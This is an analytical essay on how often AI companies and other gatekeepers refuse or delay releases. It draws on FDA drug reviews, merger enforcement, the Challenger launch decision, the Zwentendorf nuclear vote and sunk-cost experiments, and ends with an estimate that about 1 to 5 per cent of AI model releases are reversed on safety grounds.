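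The FDA was more lenient when patients had few alternatives. It approved 68 per cent of drugs with priority status on first review, and 40 per cent of the rest. It gives priority status to drugs that would significantly improve the treatment of serious conditions. The FDA can also refuse to consider an incomplete application before the main review. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* reports that this happened to 73 of 1,180 new drug applications, or 6.2 per cent.

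Health Canada, by contrast, approved 257 of the 272 new drugs it considered between December 2015 and the end of 2022, according to *New drug submissions in Canada*. It formally refused only two. Companies withdrew the other 13, in 11 cases after the regulator had found deficiencies that would have prevented approval. The formal refusal rate was 0.7 per cent, but with those 11 withdrawals included, the regulator stopped at least 13 drugs, or 4.8 per cent. A count of formal refusals would also be too low at an AI company whose engineers withdraw a model after a bad preliminary meeting.

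### When the FDA and its advisers disagree

The FDA often asks a committee of outside experts to vote on a drug before it decides. The vote is not binding, so these committees are in a similar position to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang et al., 2019) examines what happened after such votes between 2008 and 2015. The FDA departed from the advice after 22 per cent of 376 meetings, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. In three-quarters of those disagreements, the FDA was stricter than its advisers.

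A newer study seems to contradict this, but most of the contradiction disappears when the votes are followed over time. In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) found that the FDA's actions matched 88 per cent of advisory committee votes from 2010 to 2021. When the FDA and a committee disagreed about a new drug, the FDA was usually more lenient.

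| Committee's vote on a new drug | Approved within a year of the vote | Approved by 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 127 of 149 | 142 of 147 |
| Against | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |

The last column leaves out eight votes that were replaced by a later vote on the same drug. After one year, the FDA had not approved 22 drugs that its advisers supported and had approved eight that they opposed. It was therefore stricter than its advisers in 73 per cent of disagreements, almost exactly as in the earlier study. By November 2022 it had approved most of the 22 and another dozen that advisers had opposed. Many of its refusals were therefore delays, so a study that follows drugs for longer finds fewer refusals.

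A later approval does not necessarily mean the FDA ignored its advisers. For drugs it eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one, and 700 days is long enough for new trial results to arrive. But the FDA rarely asked the committee to look at the new results. It also approved two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, before the end of the trials its advisers had wanted to wait for.

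High agreement does not show that the advisers influence the FDA. They may persuade it, or they may only predict its decision. The FDA could also choose members who favour the decision it wants. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* offers a partial check on that last possibility, because half of the people who sat on these committees were temporary members. The FDA's actions matched the temporary members' recommendations after 87.5 per cent of meetings and the permanent members' after 80.7 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

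The FDA has also consulted its advisers less often, holding 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. Advisers cannot object to a drug they are never asked to review, so the agreement rate can stay at 88 per cent while their influence shrinks. But American law requires these meetings to be open to the public, with rare exceptions. When the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after a nearly unanimous vote against it, the public could see that it had overruled its advisers, and its reputation suffered. OpenAI's executives can overrule the Safety Advisory Group without that publicity.

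### Approvals just before a deadline

Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, which in return has agreed to deadlines for reviewing their drugs. In 2008 it promised to decide 90 per cent of new drug applications within ten months, and the fees covered about half of its spending on reviews. A drug could not go on sale just because the FDA missed a deadline, so the default was still refusal, but reviewers were under pressure to decide on time.

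In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14 per cent of drugs approved just before a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3 per cent of other drugs. They counted a drug as having such a problem if it left the market or had to carry a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. One of the near-deadline drugs was the painkiller Vioxx, which came off the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, as CTV News reported.

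The FDA immediately disputed the result. Its own figures showed somewhat more withdrawals among near-deadline drugs, but the difference was not statistically significant. Janet Woodcock, its head of drug evaluation, said, "FDA won't approve a drug if we're not ready," and described the deadlines as guidelines. A senior colleague had authorised managers to miss them if necessary, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

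Carpenter published a correction that July. He admitted to leaving out four or five black box warnings but said that the FDA's records had missed many more. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new figures as 15 per cent of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5 per cent of 226 others. When he followed the drugs through 2007, the shares rose to 20 and 9.7 per cent, which lowered the near-deadline drugs' risk from three times that of the others to about twice (Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*).

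These percentages are based on very few drugs. In the corrected data, about 13 near-deadline drugs and 11 others had severe problems. If four of those 13 belonged in the other group, the gap would shrink to roughly 11 per cent against 7 per cent.

In a larger follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that decisions piled up just before deadlines and that those approvals led to more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Their data on advisory committees suggested this was because reviewers had too little time at the end to discuss the drug and decide how to warn doctors about its risks. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the analysis contained clear errors and ignored other obvious explanations, such as that drugs that kept reviewers busy until the last week may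 have been harder cases from the start. After cleaning the data and adding more controls, they found no robust or significant effect. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, and neither side was disinterested.

Despite the dispute, there is moderate evidence that a deadline can weaken a review even when the reviewer has full power to refuse. AI reviewers are usually far less able to miss a deadline. The FDA's managers could miss one and accept some criticism, while OpenAI's testers had one week to assess GPT-4o before its launch, which the company had already made plans to celebrate.

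### Mergers

Large American mergers have the opposite default. Companies must report a deal to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days before completing it. If officials want more information, they issue a "second request" for documents, which extends the wait until 30 days after the companies comply. If the officials then do nothing, the deal can go ahead. If the officials want to stop the deal and the companies won't drop it, the officials have to persuade a court.

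The FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* gives the latest figures. Companies reported 2,006 deals between October 2024 and September 2025, and the agencies could legally issue second requests in 1,944 of them. They opened an initial investigation into 9.7 per cent of these and issued a second request in 41 cases, or 2.1 per cent. They took enforcement action 18 times, twice over deals that companies had not had to report, so they acted against about 0.8 per cent of reported deals.

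In twelve of the 18 actions, the deal went ahead or was due to go ahead with changes, such as selling part of the business to a competitor. UnitedHealth, for example, agreed to sell at least 164 home health and hospice locations so that it could buy the care provider Amedisys. Companies abandoned five other deals, four while under investigation and one, between two makers of heart valve devices, after a court blocked it. The agencies were still waiting for a trial over the remaining deal, an agreement between the property websites Zillow and Redfin. In the terms used for AI releases, there were twelve narrowings and five cancellations.

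Abandoned deals make the true refusal rate hard to determine. Companies may drop a merger during an investigation for unrelated reasons, such as a fall in the share price or a loss of financing, so counting every such deal would overstate how many the agencies stopped. The agencies say they try to count only deals abandoned because the investigation revealed competition concerns, but they judge the companies' motives themselves. The count also leaves out mergers that lawyers talked their clients out of before anyone filed a form. These anticipated reactions could far outnumber lawsuits.

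Outsiders can rarely check the agencies' judgement. The law firm Akin (2026), which tracks merger reviews, found that the agencies issued more than 52 second requests a year on average between 2021 and 2024. In 2025 they announced 16 enforcement actions and published only two statements explaining why they had closed an investigation. Most of the other investigations ended without an official explanation.

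The default explains at most part of the difference between 50 per cent and 0.8 per cent. Companies have to report a merger because of its size, not its potential for harm, and most mergers probably harm no one, whereas every drug application raises a serious question about safety. A fairer comparison starts with the deals that worried officials enough to issue a second request. In the 2025 fiscal year, officials issued 41 second requests and took 16 enforcement actions against reported deals, or about four actions for every ten requests. This ratio is rough because some actions concerned deals from the year before, but it suggests that officials intervene quite often once they have looked closely, even though they have to act to stop a deal.

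The history of merger review supports checking a deal before it is completed. Until Congress passed the current law in 1976, companies often merged before officials had time to object. Courts were then reluctant to break up companies that had already combined their staff and factories, even when the merger was illegal. Publishing a model's weights is even harder to undo than a merger.

### Challenger

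NASA regularly called off space shuttle launches at the last moment. Challenger was due to launch on 22 January 1986, but NASA postponed the flight three times and then called off an attempt on 27 January because of strong crosswinds. One mission cannot give a rate for the whole programme, but the last decision was easy to make. Written launch criteria set limits for conditions such as the weather, the wind was too strong, and the managers responsible agreed to try again the next day.

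The decision that night was much harder. Forecasters expected about −3°C at launch time. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, worried that the cold would harden the O-rings, the rubber seals in the rockets' joints, and make them slower to close a gap. One engineer, Roger Boisjoly, compared it to pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. On the coldest previous launch, when the seals were at about 12°C, more soot had leaked past them than on any other flight.

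Thiokol's engineers recommended on a conference call that NASA not launch with the seals below that temperature. Their vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, presented the conclusion, and the company's booster manager, Joseph Kilminster, supported it. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection, so Thiokol had a working veto at that point.

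NASA's managers never overruled Thiokol's recommendation against launching. But Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, argued that the data did not change the existing case for flying, because the joint would still have one effective seal. He also objected to Thiokol inventing a new launch criterion the night before a flight, which might keep the shuttle grounded until April. Someone else on the call pointed out that soot had leaked on a warm launch. Kilminster then asked for five minutes to talk privately with his Thiokol colleagues.

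The break lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision, and told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers, including Lund, then made the decision without polling the engineers. At about 11 pm Kilminster told NASA that Thiokol now recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

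When the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident asked Lund why he had changed his mind, he said Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its rockets were ready to fly, but this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Boisjoly had the same impression. The engineers could not meet the new standard, because the seals had leaked on several flights without failing. Mulloy denied that NASA had told Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason said NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. But Lund cast one of the four votes, and he said the criticism had made him wonder what he had missed.

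Suppose the side with the burden of proof must be 95 per cent sure of its case. If the engineers must show that the launch is safe, a 6 per cent chance of disaster is enough to stop it. If they must show that it is unsafe, the launch goes ahead even with a 94 per cent chance of disaster. For any risk between 5 and 95 per cent, the decision depends entirely on who has the burden of proof. A reviewer's estimate of the risk from a new AI model will often fall in that range.

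Written criteria had not protected the flight either. NASA had placed a formal constraint on launches in July 1985 because of damage to a seal, and Mulloy had waived it for six flights in a row. The officials above him did not know about the constraint. At about 11:30 pm on the night of the call, Mulloy spoke to one of them, Arnold Aldrich, about bad weather in the booster recovery area, but did not mention the argument over the seals, which he considered resolved at his own level. The commission concluded that the top officials would almost certainly have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts. It also noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call.

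### Zwentendorf

Austria stopped a far more expensive project at an even later stage. A group of electricity companies began building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, in April 1972. It cost about 5.2 billion schillings, or roughly €1.4 billion in today's money. The plant was already finished when Austrians voted on 5 November 1978 on a law that would have allowed it to start. They rejected the law by 1,606,777 votes to 1,576,709, with 50.47 per cent against.

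The narrow result held, and parliament banned nuclear power the following month, although it had unanimously backed the programme in the 1960s. The plant has never produced electricity from its reactor. The builders had spent the money and could point to a nearly even vote, but they could not dismiss the voters, reorganise them or ask them to switch roles. The voters also bore the cost of the unused plant only indirectly, through taxes and electricity bills. Experiments on sunk costs suggest that people find it hard to abandon a nearly finished project, but this may be less true of people who did not build it.

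Zwentendorf is famous partly because it is so unusual, so it is not evidence that late vetoes usually hold. It also doesn't show whether the vote was right, because nobody knows whether the plant would have had a serious accident.

### What makes refusal common

The table compares each gate's circumstances with those of a typical AI release. "Thiokol's engineers" refers to their position by the end of the evening.

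| Condition | FDA | Merger agencies | Thiokol's engineers | Austrian voters | AI company's reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project waits without approval | Yes | Only for a limited time | No | Yes | Often on paper, for models with dangerous abilities |
| The other side must prove its case | Yes | No | No | No formal burden | Partly |
| Limits set in advance | Standards of evidence | A general legal test | None for cold seals | None | For some dangers |
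| Independent of the builder | Yes, though companies pay fees | Yes | No | Yes | Rarely |
| The project can return after changes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Usually, within weeks |

Refusal is most common at the FDA, which meets all five conditions at least partly. The last condition may matter more than it seems to, because companies learn from a first refusal what is missing, and nearly half of the refused drugs reached the market later. An FDA reviewer can therefore refuse a promising drug without ending its chance of approval, much as a launch manager can call off an attempt because of wind and try again the next day.

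Refusing to release an AI model causes an unusually short, repairable delay. OpenAI had a replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra on sale 50 days after cancelling that model, while drugs that were refused and later approved typically waited more than a year. If a short, repairable delay were enough to make refusal common, AI companies should refuse models more readily than the FDA refuses drugs. Nothing in the public record suggests that they do, though there could be many private refusals.

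Who loses money from the delay probably explains more. The FDA does not lose sales when it refuses a drug, and the applicant cannot dismiss its staff. An AI company loses sales when its executives refuse to release a model, and those executives employ the people who advise them to refuse. OpenAI's board committee is further removed from that pressure, though its overlap with the corporation's board limits its independence. Governments are the furthest removed, as the United States showed when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Zwentendorf suggests that an independent body's refusal can last even without agreed criteria or a chance to try again, though independence does not make the refusal correct.

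AI companies' rules seem to have a stronger default, since several require a dangerous model to wait for approval. Thiokol's recommendation against launching Challenger also meant waiting, until its engineers were pressed to prove that a launch was unsafe and its managers withdrew the recommendation. A written default therefore depends on people being able to defend it under pressure just before a launch. A competition official starts with a weak default but can go to court, and the companies he is challenging cannot get his manager to withdraw the case by demanding that he prove it to them first.

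AI companies only partly meet the condition on proof. OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra as possibly Critical because it could not rule that out, and a drug reviewer would treat an unanswered question the same way. But that rule covers a model's abilities, so it would not have helped the testers who had only an impression that something was wrong with the 2025 update to GPT-4o. Relying on a company's own tests need not make a reviewer powerless, since the FDA also relies on evidence from applicants, but it does when a gap in those tests counts in favour of release.

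Some AI dangers, such as help with biological weapons, have limits set in advance, but for others, such as deceiving users, the limits are missing or vague. When a limit is clear, the reviewer does not have to argue about whether a concern is serious enough to block a release. NASA had a limit for crosswinds but none for cold seals. On 27 January 1986 its managers postponed the launch because of wind without an argument, but that night they disputed Thiokol's advice to wait for warmer weather, and Thiokol withdrew it. As with the six waivers, a limit in a company safety framework offers little protection if the manager responsible for the schedule can set it aside without telling anyone above him.

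## Experiments on stopping a project near completion

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to keep investing in a project because a lot has already gone into it. An executive with this tendency might approve the release of a finished model that he would have refused to start building. Researchers have looked for this tendency since the 1970s, mostly by asking people to manage imaginary companies with failing projects.

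### Responsibility for the first decision

Barry Staw published the best-known experiment in 1976. He asked 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois to make investment decisions for a company. Some chose whether its consumer or industrial division should get $10 million, while others learned that another financial officer had already chosen. All of them then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or kept declining. Finally, they divided a further $20 million between the two divisions.

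Students who had made the first choice themselves gave the chosen division more money than students who had not, with an effect size (*d*) of 0.49. Effect size here is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Students also gave more to a chosen division that had declined than to one that had recovered (*d* = 0.55), and they gave most when they had picked the declining division themselves. Staw proposed that people keep funding a failing choice in order to justify having made it.

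In *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025) registered their plan in advance and repeated the experiment with 400 people recruited online. The table shows the average amount of the $20 million that went to the division chosen first.

| Result of the first investment | Participant had chosen the division | Someone else had chosen it |
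|---|---|---|
| Division recovered | $11.5 million | $9.0 million |
| Division declined | $8.4 million | $7.0 million |

People again favoured a division they had picked themselves (*d* = 0.41). But they gave more to divisions that had recovered than to those that had declined (*d* = 0.53), the reverse of Staw's finding. The effect of having picked the division was not detectably larger after a failure than after a success, and those who had picked a declining division gave it only 42 per cent of the new money. So an executive who approved a training run may well favour releasing the model, but this experiment gives no reason to expect bad safety results to strengthen that preference.

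Other replications have also failed or had mixed results. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists a failed attempt from 2021 and one with mixed results from 2022 under *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. The failed attempt used Polish-speaking participants, and Dhanda and colleagues suggest that translating the materials may have made a difference. Dhanda and colleagues also failed to reproduce a later experiment by Wong and Kwong, in which people imagined betting $10 that a bus would soon arrive and then decided whether to continue the bet. Personal responsibility had a large effect in the original (*d* = 0.81), but the new study, with 568 participants, found no support for it.

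Experiments in which people play for money give better evidence. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) describes three experiments, with 51, 49 and 80 participants, based on a simplified form of poker. In the second experiment, a player or a computer made the first bet, another card appeared, and the player decided whether to bet again. Betting again paid off on average if the chance of losing was below two-thirds. When players had not favoured a hand at the outset, their odds of betting again were almost six times as high if they had made the first bet themselves as if the computer had made it at random. They were also more likely to bet again after their own bet than after a bet by a computer adviser that they knew followed the odds.

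The same players sometimes folded hands that were worth playing. Responsibility made them less likely to do so, so it improved their decisions about good hands but worsened their decisions about bad ones. By analogy, a reviewer with no stake in a model might catch more dangerous releases but also raise more false alarms.

The effect of responsibility does not seem to arise only because people choose projects they already like. The poker study measured players' initial preferences and still found the effect after allowing for them. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis, found that liking the first choice had a small effect of its own, too small to account for the effect of responsibility. But it also found no more escalation in studies where participants had made the first decision themselves than in studies that merely assigned it to them, which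 is some evidence against Staw's explanation.

### Money spent or nearness to completion

Past spending could encourage people to continue a project even if they did not choose it. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined 62 samples in which people decided whether to put more money into a project. Sunk costs, meaning unrecoverable spending, made them more willing to continue, with an average effect of 0.44 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.27 to 0.62). Adding about 75 unpublished samples with no effect would bring the average down to 0.2.

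Suppose a reviewer would stop eight out of ten dangerous models if nothing had yet been spent on them. If sunk costs shifted her judgement by the average effect of 0.44 standard deviations, she would stop six or seven, so her review would be weaker but still useful. Results varied widely between studies. In one computer game about digging for treasure, most players ignored what they had spent on reaching an island when they decided whether to keep digging. Familiarity with economics did not reliably protect people from the effect, which was larger when more time had passed between the first investment and the later one.

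Many of these experiments have a flaw that matters for late vetoes. A project that has used 90 per cent of its budget is usually also about 90 per cent finished, so participants may continue because of the money already spent or because little work remains. In a 1990 study by Howard Garland, willingness to continue rose steadily with the share of the budget spent, but participants could reasonably have taken that share as a sign of progress.

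In 1993 Donald Conlon and Howard Garland varied the amount already spent on a project independently of how close it was to completion. Some participants read about a project that had cost a lot but was far from finished, and others about one that had cost little but was nearly done. Nearness to completion made people more willing to continue, while the amount already spent had little effect. In a 2000 study of information technology projects, researchers found that this "completion effect" best explained escalation, the continued commitment of resources to a failing project. They described the effect as replacing the goal of making money with the goal of finishing.

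For AI releases, the distinction between money spent and closeness to completion means that a modest upgrade could be as hard to stop in its last week as an expensive flagship model. Making models cheaper to train would therefore not be enough to solve the problem. An earlier veto would help more, because reviewers would assess the model before the project was close to completion.

Nearness to completion may also affect what reviewers are told. *The Consequences of Completion* (Jensen et al., 2011) linked it to people's willingness to conceal bad news about a project in three studies, one of them with groups. If engineers behave this way in the last weeks before a launch, a safety committee could receive its least candid evidence just when it has to decide. Its members might then approve a dangerous model even if they feel no attachment to it.

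### When finishing is the sensible choice

A strong objection to treating the completion effect as a mistake is that continuing is often the right decision near the end of a project, even if the project should never have been started. The remaining cost is small by then, and the whole benefit is still to come.

Suppose a company budgets $100 million for a product. A competitor then launches a better one, and the company expects only $40 million in sales. If it has spent $20 million when it gets this news, finishing would cost another $80 million to earn $40 million, so it should stop. If it has spent $90 million, finishing costs only $10 million more and leaves it $30 million better off than stopping. A manager who would cancel the project in the first case but finish it in the second isn't being irrational.

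A finished AI model is an extreme case, because almost all of the development cost is in the past. But the argument covers only costs and benefits, and any harm from the release is also still to come. Suppose that launching the product in the example carries a 1 per cent chance of doing $5 billion of damage to outsiders, which the company would not have to pay for. Finishing still earns the company $30 million, but the expected damage is $50 million, so the company and outsiders together are $20 million worse off. The remaining cost has fallen from $80 million to $10 million as the project neared completion, but the danger has not changed.

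If another $20 million would remove the danger, repairing the product and then launching it would leave everyone together $10 million better off than cancelling. The company alone would still earn $20 million more by launching without the repair. A reviewer who asks for a delay only has to argue that the company has left a cost out of its calculation, not that the project was a mistake.

Critics have raised the same objection to the experiments. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) explains that most early studies did not tell participants what continuing would cost and earn compared with stopping, so nobody can say that a participant who continued was wrong. *Is Sunk Cost Fallacy a Fallacy?*, an online essay, argues that there are few clear signs that sunk costs cause real problems, since much of the apparent error could be part of a sensible way of learning. The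 essay adds that they probably do cause trouble in large organisations, which would include the companies that build frontier models.

### Managers with a losing product

The best answer to the critics comes from two experiments that gave participants the missing figures. In Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, senior executives decided whether to continue with a product whose launch had gone badly. Between 45 and 100 per cent continued, depending on the condition. In the control condition, 14 of 41 (34 per cent) continued. All 20 academic experts who were given the financial information chose to stop.

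Biyalogorsky and colleagues gave a similar case to 142 MBA students and mid-level managers. In the scenario, a company could spend $2.5 million on machinery to make an improved valve for large trucks. Some participants decided whether to launch the valve and then, in the scenario, took charge of it, with the promise of fast promotion if it succeeded. Others gave their opinions anonymously and, in the scenario, worked on something else for two years before returning to help with the next decision. Everyone then learned that the valve had won fewer customers than expected because of an uncorrectable production fault. An analyst's report showed that selling the equipment would bring in more than continuing.

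The researchers excluded 12 people who had not wanted to launch or whose forecasts suggested that they would not have. Of the remaining 130, 68 kept the valve. The researchers concluded that early optimism was the main cause, and that being in charge was not necessary. People who had started with a high opinion of the valve judged its later results too kindly and gave less weight to a factor once it had turned out badly. Similarly, a release committee could decide that an honesty test was never very important after a model does poorly on it.

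The evidence that optimism affects the decision to continue is stronger than the evidence that responsibility does not. Being in charge multiplied the odds of continuing by about 2.3. Once the researchers controlled for participants' opinions of the valve, this estimate was no longer statistically significant. But it had barely fallen, to about 2.2, and had mainly become less certain, so a larger experiment might well find that both optimism and responsibility matter.

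Novelty may make the problem worse. Schmidt wrote his dissertation, *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process* (1996), under Roger Calantone. In later work, including a 2002 article, the two reported that managers often persist with struggling projects, especially innovative ones. A frontier model is innovative almost by definition, and its developers can easily believe that the next round of training will fix its problems.

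In both valve studies, the product had already been on sale for two years, so neither study tests the completion effect. The participants' choice was like deciding whether to withdraw an AI model after its release. The experiments that did vary nearness to completion mostly lacked a clear standard for when continuing was wrong. So there is good evidence that managers keep products they should drop and that people like to finish what is nearly finished, but much less that nearness to completion causes them to make the wrong decision.

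### Which remedies work

Boulding and colleagues tested five ways to help executives drop a failing product. Bringing in a new decision-maker worked best, followed closely by a stopping rule that someone else wrote and the executives accepted before the launch. With each of the five, a larger share of executives continued with the product than in the control condition. The table lists evidence from other studies.

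| Remedy | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Give the decision to someone new | Experiment with executives; study of bank lending; test in a working organisation | Reduced escalation but did not end it; support in the working organisation was conditional |
| Stopping rule set in advance by someone else | Experiment with executives | Almost as effective as a new decision-maker |
| Stopping rule that managers set for themselves | Experiment with executives | Little help; some managers ignored their own rule |
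| Better information | Experiment with executives | Little help |
| Reduce the risk that the project will fail | Test in a working organisation | No support |
| Teach managers to write down how they might be wrong | Recommended by Biyalogorsky and colleagues, not tested in their experiment | Unknown |

Dunegan, Barton and Duchon's *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* reports a test in a working organisation, which is valuable because most advice about escalation came from experiments on students. The 2022 replication examined the same remedy, a change of responsibility, and had mixed results, so the evidence for even the best-supported item in the table is not fully secure.

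A new decision-maker helps less if that person already knows the project. In the valve experiment, participants who had not made the launch decision still tended to continue if they had formed a good opinion of the product earlier. A director who has heard optimistic briefings about a model for six months is therefore a weaker safeguard than an outside examiner who first sees it with the test results. The examiner would still know how much the company had spent, however, and might be reluctant to waste it. In eight experiments with 6,076 participants, Olivola (2018, *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect*) found that people also respond to money that others have spent.

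The result on stopping rules raises a concern about AI companies' safety frameworks, because the companies write these themselves. A framework may work like an outside rule for the staff who review a particular model, since someone else wrote it before the model existed. For the executives who approved it and can revise it, it is closer to a rule they set for themselves. A limit set by statute would more closely match the remedy that worked in the experiments.

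Better information made little difference in the experiment, where the figures already favoured stopping and more detail had little to add. A safety reviewer often has a test result that could mean several things, and a better test might change her mind. But executives may still release a model when the evidence against it is clear, since about half of the participants in the valve experiment had clear evidence and continued.

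### From lost money to harm

Most participants in this research had nothing at stake. Roth and colleagues found few studies with real economic consequences, and only three samples of non-students who were familiar with economic decisions. The experiments do not necessarily exaggerate the sunk-cost effect, since for decisions about continuing a project it was larger in surveys and field studies than in invented scenarios. However, it tended to be smaller among non-students.

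Participants also usually decided alone, whereas a company's release decision involves staff reviewers, executives and sometimes a board. A group might include someone willing to say the project should stop, but it might also pressure that person to agree, as happened at Thiokol the night before the Challenger launch. In one experiment with groups of three, described in the poker study, responsibility for the first decision still encouraged people to continue, and more so when they saw the outcome as a loss. One experiment is too little evidence to say whether a committee does better than an individual.

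The largest difference between the valve experiment and the release of a frontier model is who suffers if the project continues. In the experiment, keeping the product lost the company money, so dropping it was both the right decision and in the company's interest, yet half of the participants still chose wrongly. With a dangerous model, the company may profit from the release while outsiders bear much of the harm. An executive could then release it without any psychological bias, just by following the company's interests. Neither giving the decision to a new person employed by the company nor teaching executives about sunk costs would correct that.

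But people may be more willing to stop a project that could kill someone than one that loses money. Testing this would require an experiment on a nearly finished product that is profitable for its maker but dangerous to others, with the time left before launch varying between groups. None of these studies did that, so their effect sizes don't estimate how often an AI company's reviewers would fail to veto a dangerous model.

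## What the counts say about assurance

The experiments give no refusal rate for AI companies, so an estimate has to come from the companies' own record. The table lists the known cases by date, including releases that went ahead even though the review was weak, disputed or missing.

| Date | Release | Gate or decision-maker | Result | Length of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-4 test in Bing, India | Deployment Safety Board | Not stopped | None |
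| Late 2022 | GPT-4 enhancements | OpenAI's board, relying on the Deployment Safety Board | Board misinformed; release unclear | Unknown |
| February 2023 | Bing chatbot | Microsoft's responsible AI guidelines | Not stopped | None |
| March 2023 | Bard | Google's senior leaders | Not stopped | None |
| June 2023 | Bard in the EU | Irish data protection regulator | Delay in one region | About a month |
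| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | Deployment Safety Board | Disputed | None known |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | Tests under OpenAI's safety framework | Not stopped | None |
| June 2024 | Meta AI in the EU | Irish regulator's request, then Meta | Delay in one region | About nine months |
| August 2024 to May 2026 | Two unnamed OpenAI models | Safety and Security Committee | Two delays | Unknown |
| April 2025 | GPT-4o update | Pre-launch review, then OpenAI's executives | Not stopped, then withdrawn | Withdrawn after four days |
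| July 2025 | OpenAI's open-weight model | Apparently executives | Delay | About three weeks |
| December 2025 to March 2026 | ChatGPT's adult mode | Executives | Delay, then cancellation | Three months, then indefinite |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department | Two withdrawals | 19 days; 14 days for selected users of Mythos 5 |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 | US government request | Narrowing | 12 days |
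| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, under its safeguards rule | Probable delay, narrower access | Up to 27 days |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI; deciding body not public | Cancellation | 50 days until a replacement |

The table contains 12 reversals, or 11 if one of the committee's two delays is the same as the open-weight model's delay. Six were delays, three were withdrawals after launch, one was a narrowing and two were cancellations. The cancellations were of one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and one feature, adult mode.

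Formal gates account for fewer of these reversals than the number of committees and written rules might suggest. OpenAI's committee asked for two delays, and OpenAI applied its own safeguards rule to GPT-6 Astra. Executives seem to have decided three cases without a formal refusal: the open-weight model, adult mode and the withdrawal of the GPT-4o update. GPT-6.1 Astra could belong in either group, because the deciding body is not public. Governments prompted the remaining five reversals. Only two of those five, both under the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic, involved a gate publicly overriding a company that disagreed.

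### A range for the reversal rate

GovAI's count of 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic is one possible denominator for June 2018 to May 2026. The numerator depends on what is counted. The table shows no cancelled model in those eight years, although OpenAI announced one cancellation for other reasons. In February 2025 Sam Altman said the company would "no longer ship o3 as a standalone model", as Al-Sibai reported in *As Hype Fades, OpenAI Suddenly Cancels Release of Its Hot Upcoming AI*. OpenAI released o3 after all two months later. The cancellation was a change of product strategy and is not evidence about safety gates, but a careless count of cancelled models would include it.

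The period includes three or four worldwide reversals over safety: the open-weight model's delay, the withdrawal of the GPT-4o update and the committee's two delays, one of which may be a duplicate. That is about 1 per cent of 375. A strict count would include only the open-weight model, because it is the only named model that OpenAI held back before launch, and would give a rate of 0.3 per cent.

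A generous count would include models that companies offered only to selected users. GovAI lists three from early 2026: GPT-5.5 Cyber, Claude Mythos and GPT Rosalind. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, refers to Anthropic's "decision to withhold Mythos", which sounds like a reversal, but no public evidence shows that any of the three replaced a planned general launch. If all three had, there would be seven reversals, or 1.9 per cent. Including late launches in the EU and Britain would raise the share above 11 per cent, but most of those delays concerned personal data and affected a single market.

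The denominator, the four companies' 375 releases, is probably a bigger problem than the numerator. The companies averaged one release every eight days for eight years, and few of these can have faced a serious final review. Many came out before the companies had safety committees. Others were presumably minor versions that reviewers had little reason to block.

There is no agreed way to separate a new model from a variant. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, AIAL, a research group in Dublin, examined the training-data summaries that developers publish under EU rules and had trouble working out which models they covered. Many developers named one model and left out its derivatives. Google used a single document for a broad "family", but Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for related models. The same product line could therefore count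 as one release or half a dozen.

If only one in five of the 375 releases was a substantial new model, which is a guess, the denominator would fall to 75 and the rate for three or four reversals would rise to between 4 and 5 per cent. A reasonable range for publicly known, worldwide, safety-related reversals is therefore about 1 to 5 per cent of releases. Taking the strictest and the most generous choices together would widen that range to between 0.3 and 9 per cent.

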